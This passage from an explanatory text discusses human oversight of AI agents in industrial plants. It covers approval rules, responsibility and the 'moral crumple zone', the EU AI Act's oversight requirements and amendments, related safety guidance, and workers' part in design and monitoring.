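The formula doesn't work when $p$ depends on facts outside the plant's data. Nobody can use sensor readings to estimate the chance that a mechanic is working on the spare pump, and the risk of an injury shouldn't be weighed against the time saved by skipping a three-minute check. The agent should always ask the operator before acting in such cases.

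Time sets a separate condition. If the operator can't notice and judge the request before waiting does harm, asking only delays the response, so engineers and operators have to decide in advance what the agent or the fallback may do. On the reactor, the rule might work out like this:

| Proposed action | If it is wrong | Time to decide | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the cooling valve by 5 points | Slight overcooling, easily undone | Several minutes | Act within limits and log it |
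| Cut the feed by 10%, valve 85% open | Lost product, but the feed can go back up | 40 minutes before a shutdown | Veto within ten minutes |
| Start the spare pump | Possible injury | 20 minutes or more | Approval after a check at the pump |
| Cut the feed by 30% at 88°C | More lost product | Under 5 minutes | Act at once under a limit agreed in advance |

The reactor's engineers originally required approval for every feed cut. This is reasonable for a new agent at first, but it takes the operator's attention for a reversible action and becomes dangerous when the tank is at 88°C and the operator is on the phone. If the new rule reduces requests from 40 a shift to three, the operator can spend ten minutes on each, including a call to the outside crew, and still spend only a quarter as much time on approvals as before.

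## Responsibility, legal duties and the workforce's say

When an operator approves an agent's request, the control system can log the operator's name, the action and the time. If the action turns out badly, investigators will probably find that entry first, and it implicates the operator. Whether the operator deserves blame depends on things the log may leave out, such as what the screen showed and how many other requests were waiting.

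### Four kinds of responsibility

Suppose the thermometer shared by the reactor agent and the control room has drifted and reads 7°C too low. The tank is at 84°C, but every screen shows 77°C. At 02:16 the agent requests approval to close the cooling valve from 60% to 40% open, giving as its reason that cool feed has left the tank too cold. The operator, who has two more requests waiting, looks at the temperature on the screen and approves. The tank heats up, and the 88°C alarm comes too late to help because it uses the same wrong reading. At 95°C the safety system, which has its own thermometer, shuts the reactor down, and the shutdown spoils \$50,000 of product.

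"Responsibility" can mean several things here:

| Kind | Meaning | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Having helped bring the loss about | The operator who approved, the technician who missed the drift, the engineers who gave the agent and the screens one thermometer |
| Role | A duty that comes with a job | The operator had to judge the request, and the maintenance manager had to keep the thermometer accurate |
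| Moral | Deserving blame | Depends on what each person could have known and done |
| Legal | Having to pay, losing a license or facing prosecution | Usually the company first, and individuals in some cases, depending on the country |

A person can be causally responsible for an outcome without being to blame for it, though the two are easily confused. The operator's approval helped cause the shutdown, but nearly any competent person looking at 77°C would have approved too. The agent also helped cause it, but only the humans involved can be held to account.

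### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people who work with automation can protect the technology in a similar way. After an accident, the nearest human takes the blame, even if they had little control, and the system keeps its reputation.

Her industrial example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open, and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off pumps that had started automatically. More than a third of the core melted. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. The presidential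 commission found systemic problems but also wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures."

In a more recent case, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software misclassified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the manufacturer's automatic braking. The safety driver was looking down. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

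Elish's best argument is about how autopilots are certified. Under US rules, an aircraft's autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. When an accident results from the way pilot and autopilot interact, no certified part has failed, so only the pilot can be said to have failed. The same could happen to a plant operator if the agent had passed its tests and the validator had applied its rules correctly.

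Blame doesn't always fall this way. Elish gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press and the plaintiffs blamed the software and its manufacturer. The technicians could not have known anything was wrong, and by the time the accidents became public, investigators had already traced the fault after months of inquiry.

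Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mostly in the United States, not about legal liability. A handful of famous accidents can't show how common the pattern is. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020) provides some experimental support. Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people to judge hypothetical crashes. When only the human or only the car made a mistake, people put more blame on the one that made it. When the two shared control and both made mistakes, people blamed the car less than the human.

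The drifting thermometer fits Elish's argument well. The agent responded sensibly to a wrong reading, the control system carried out an approved command, and the log contains one person's name. A hurried internal investigation of the spoiled batch could blame that person, just as the headlines blamed the operators in 1979.

The operator would deserve some blame if the safety system's thermometer also appeared on the screen and read 84°C, the procedure required operators to compare the two readings before approving, and the operator had ten quiet minutes but didn't look. This would be true even though the engineers could have had software compare the readings. The idea of a moral crumple zone is a good reason to investigate further before blaming the operator, but it doesn't excuse everyone who approves a bad request.

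### The case for naming a person

One argument for naming a responsible operator is that somebody has to answer for each decision. If responsibility is spread across a supplier, an engineering team and three shifts, everyone can assume that someone else checked. A named operator has a reason to look at the gauge, to refuse and to speak up. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines can't answer to society in the same way. Skitka's group also found some experimental support, as people made fewer errors with automation when they were accountable for accuracy.

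But people in those experiments had accurate gauges in front of them. Accountability can make an operator check more carefully, but the operator still can't see a reading that isn't on the screen. Holding the operator responsible therefore makes sense only under much the same conditions that make approval effective: the power to refuse, time to finish the check, and evidence that doesn't come from the agent or the sensor it used.

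Time is the easiest of these to take away without noticing. Checking forty requests a shift at three minutes each takes two hours. If a manager adds two distillation columns and leaves the operator one hour for requests, the operator must either cut the average check to 90 seconds or leave half the requests unread. The manager has chosen weaker checking, perhaps without realizing it, and should answer for the bad actions that get through as a result.

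A company can name in advance who is responsible for the thermometer's calibration, the agent's limits, the operator's workload and software updates, and hold the operator responsible only for judgments made with adequate evidence. It can also log what was on the screen at each approval. In the thermometer case, that log would show within a few minutes that the operator was not at fault.

### What the EU AI Act requires of design

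The European Union's AI Act makes some of these conditions law for systems it classes as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July. The law firm Osborne Clarke published the amended text as *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The Act calls the supplier of an AI system the provider and the company that uses it the deployer. It uses "operator" for both companies and for importers and distributors, but not for the person in the control room.

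Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The left column below summarizes its requirements, and the right column gives a possible design for the reactor.

| The people overseeing the system must be able to | On the reactor |
|---|---|
| Understand its capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | A notice that engineers trained the agent on one product, and an alarm on the valve position |
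| Remain aware of automation bias | Simulator drills in which some requests are wrong |
| Interpret its output correctly | "Cut feed by 10%, gains about 20 minutes" instead of a valve number |
| Decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output | A switch for each valve that needs nobody's permission |
| Interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state | A stop button that leads to PID control with less feed |

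The article does not require a person to approve each action. An agent could act alone within limits if someone can monitor and stop it. The oversight measures have to match the risk, the level of autonomy and the context. Providers also have to build in automatic logging and state in the instructions which foreseeable circumstances reduce the system's accuracy.

The automation bias clause in Article 14 is probably the weakest. The airline pilots in Mosier's experiment showed automation bias even though they knew the right response. A training course that tells operators about the bias might satisfy a lenient inspector but would prevent few bad approvals. Article 14 also sets no measure of effective oversight, such as the share of bad requests that operators must catch.

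The EU AI Act does more to give human overseers power and information than to give them enough time. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" could include enough staff, but another clause leaves companies free to organize their own resources. The Act requires two people to verify a match from certain facial recognition systems before anyone acts on it, but has no such rule for opening a valve in a chemical plant.

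### Which plant systems count as high-risk

An industrial agent can become high-risk in two main ways. It can serve as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It can also be a safety component of a product, or the product itself, when EU product law requires an outside body to assess that product. The product route matters more for refineries and chemical plants because they are not on the list of critical infrastructure. The relevant product laws include those on pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, both of which are common in these plants.

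The July amendment tried to clarify what a safety component is. Software used solely for non-safety-related performance optimization, automation or quality control does not qualify, but any system whose failure would endanger health and safety does. An agent that adjusts a column to save steam seems not to qualify. But if its failure could overheat a reactor, the company would have to argue that the separate safety system keeps people out of danger. That argument seems reasonable if the safety system is a well-tested shutdown, but much weaker if the agent might mask a fault until little time is left to respond. Osborne Clarke's text contains no rule for deciding such cases.

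None of the Act's high-risk duties apply yet. According to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026), they start on December 2, 2027 for the standalone uses listed in Annex III and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

| Agent | Probable position in EU law | Start of the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Saves steam on a column, and its failure endangers nobody | Not high-risk | – |
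| Safety component in gas or electricity supply | High-risk under the AI Act | December 2, 2027 |
| Safety component of pressure equipment that needs outside assessment | High-risk under the AI Act | August 2, 2028 |
| Safety component of a machine | Machinery Regulation | January 20, 2027, with AI rules to follow |
| Evaluates operators' performance | High-risk under the AI Act | December 2, 2027 |

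The delay also affects agents that plants install before the duties begin. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems already on the market by then, unless someone later changes their design significantly. Companies will have to work out whether retraining an agent counts as such a change.

A company can also take on the supplier's duties by accident. It becomes the provider if it turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, for example by using a general-purpose language model as a safety component in a gas network. The original supplier then has to tell the company about known limitations and failure modes, unless the supplier had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

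### Machinery, liability and nuclear plants

The Machinery Regulation covers new machines such as robots and packaging lines, as well as software that acts as a safety component. It applies from January 20, 2027, according to a legislative update from AREA (2026), a European refrigeration contractors' association.

Until July, AI in machinery was due to come under both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's high-risk rules. The amendment moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where Article 14, which requires design for human oversight, does not apply directly. The European Commission must instead add the high-risk requirements to the Machinery Regulation through secondary legislation, according to the online commentary *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*. In principle, manufacturers will then not need a separate assessment under the AI Act, according to Eurogip's *Machinery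 Regulation 2023/1230*. The human oversight duty should therefore return in another law, but its wording for machines will depend on what the Commission adopts.

The Machinery Regulation already requires makers of machines with self-evolving behavior and varying levels of autonomy to design them, where relevant, to communicate their planned actions, such as what they will do and why, in a way their operators can understand. This requirement is close to the transparency levels that researchers developed for military agents. IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* stresses how much depends on the term "self-evolving." The term plainly covers software that keeps learning in use, but it is less clear whether it covers a policy that engineers train once and then freeze.

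A separate EU law covers defective products, including software, that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A mechanic injured by a faulty agent could claim compensation from the agent's supplier without proving negligence. The company could not use this law to claim for its \$50,000 of spoiled product, because the law excludes property used only for professional purposes.

In the United States, nuclear rules address human control more directly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long required that nobody operate equipment that can affect a reactor's power without the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator at the controls. The rule predates AI agents and doesn't settle whether an operator could consent in advance to a range of actions. In its 2023 strategic plan for AI, the NRC sorts possible uses into four levels, from AI that informs a person's decision to AI that decides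 without human intervention, and expects that higher levels may need more scrutiny.

### Two government guides

Cybersecurity agencies have been more specific than most regulators about AI in plants. In December 2025, CISA and its partners published a guide to AI in operational technology, the equipment that runs physical processes. In May 2026, six agencies from five countries, led by the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It mainly covers language-model agents in ordinary IT systems and refers readers to the December guide for plants.

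| | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop | Human approval before high-impact actions |
| Where to begin | On test equipment, before the live plant | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, with access widened in steps |
| When performance falls | Thresholds for returning to non-AI systems | Roll back the agent's autonomy |
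| People's skills | Keep manual skills, and check AI against other sensors or human senses | Build knowledge of AI across the organization |

CISA and its partners warn that when AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. They advise companies to negotiate contracts that let them disable AI features and that require vendors to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice.

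Plants could easily overlook the May guide's rule that designers or the people running the system, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe how responsibility can become unclear when several agents plan, retrieve information and act in turn, since each has only part of the task and the logs are fragmented. They recommend assigning accountability for errors in advance.

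Some plants where agents already control valves conflict only slightly with the guides, which advise limits rather than a ban. The tightly bounded agent at Yokkaichi looks much like what the December guide recommends. The agents at Fadhili are a larger step because they control a whole gas treatment unit.

The Ruwais trial is harder to reconcile with either guide. Correcting abnormal situations is not a low-risk task, and without more detail from Honeywell, outsiders can't tell how tight the agents' limits were.

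Supporters of closed-loop control can fairly reply that the guides contain no plant data, whereas closed-loop control at Yokkaichi has run for more than four years. A good record on one column is evidence against a blanket requirement for approval. But the agencies also worry about attackers, and years without a malfunction don't show that an agent would resist someone feeding it false readings. Both guides are voluntary, but after an accident a lawyer could cite them as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

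### Operators' part in design

The AI Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system at work. It does not give workers a vote, but it allows member states to adopt stronger protections for them.

Some national laws go much further. Norway's Working Environment Act gives employees and their representatives the right to take part in designing the systems they use to plan and carry out their work. Havtil, which regulates safety in the Norwegian oil and gas industry, enforces that law offshore. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of the works council, which employees elect, to introduce technology that can monitor their behavior or performance. An agent that logs which operator overrode it, and when, would almost certainly fall under this rule. Employers must also inform the council when they plan to use AI, and the council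 can bring in an outside expert to assess it.

An agent is likely to be safer if operators help design it. They know, for example, that the feed tank's level gauge sticks, or that three minutes is too short for a check at the pump in winter. They can use that knowledge to shape the agent's limits, its veto times and the wording of its requests, but only if they join before engineers have fixed these things. A demonstration in the last week trains operators but doesn't give them a part in the design.

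The evidence for involving workers is encouraging but indirect. Jun He and William King pooled studies of software projects in *The Role of User Participation in Information Systems Development* (2008) and found that participation had small to moderate benefits, which were larger for users' attitudes and behavior than for productivity. A 2008 review by Irina Rivilis and colleagues found partial to moderate evidence that involving workers in the physical design of their jobs reduced injuries and sick leave. In a survey the OECD reported in *The impact of AI on the workplace* (2023), workers in manufacturing and finance were more likely to say AI had improved their performance and working conditions if their employers had consulted them about new technology.

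The OECD survey can't show that consulting workers caused the difference, because companies that consult them may be better employers in other ways. There also appears to be no study comparing plants where operators helped design an AI agent with plants where they didn't. Even if workers accept an agent, they may not use it safely. A crew that helped design it may like it and therefore check it less, so a plant has to measure safe use separately, for example by how many bad requests operators catch.

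### Monitoring and the fear of replacement

The log that could clear an operator of blame after an accident also records how long they took to answer each request and how often they overruled the agent. A manager could use it to rank operators. An operator who expects this has a reason to approve requests quickly and rarely overrule the agent, which defeats the purpose of having a person review them.

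Electronic monitoring of workers seems to do little for their performance. Daniel Ravid and colleagues (2022) combined 94 samples, totalling more than 23,000 people, in *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes*. Monitoring had essentially no correlation with performance (−0.01) and a weak positive correlation with stress (0.11). Workers' attitudes were better where employers monitored openly and less invasively. Monitoring may still improve performance in some jobs, and the result doesn't cover logs that engineers use only to improve an agent.

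The EU AI Act classifies AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance as high-risk. It also bans AI that infers employees' emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act doesn't treat fatigue as an emotion, so the ban would not cover a camera that detects a drowsy operator, though the camera would still raise privacy concerns.

Before the agent is deployed, a company can avoid much of the problem by agreeing with the workforce on who may see individual records and for what purpose. For example, engineers could see results for whole crews, and an investigator could open an individual record after an incident. The agreement should also cover the deliberately bad requests used to test whether operators are paying attention. If a missed test leads to a warning letter, crews will focus on recognizing tests.

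Fear of job loss can do similar damage. About three in five workers in the OECD survey worried about losing their jobs to AI within ten years. Control-room operators have a specific reason to worry, because Honeywell plans for each of them to run more equipment. An operator who sees the agent as a replacement may not report the cases it handles badly, which are the ones engineers most need to know about.

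Reassurance works only if it is true. If managers plan to keep the crew at its present size for two years, they can put that in writing before the trial. If they plan to cut it, the crew will find out, and the company would lose the operators' help with the agent if it had promised otherwise. Managers would do better to publish the plan and cut the crew only if simulator trials show that the smaller crew can cope with an upset after the agent has failed.
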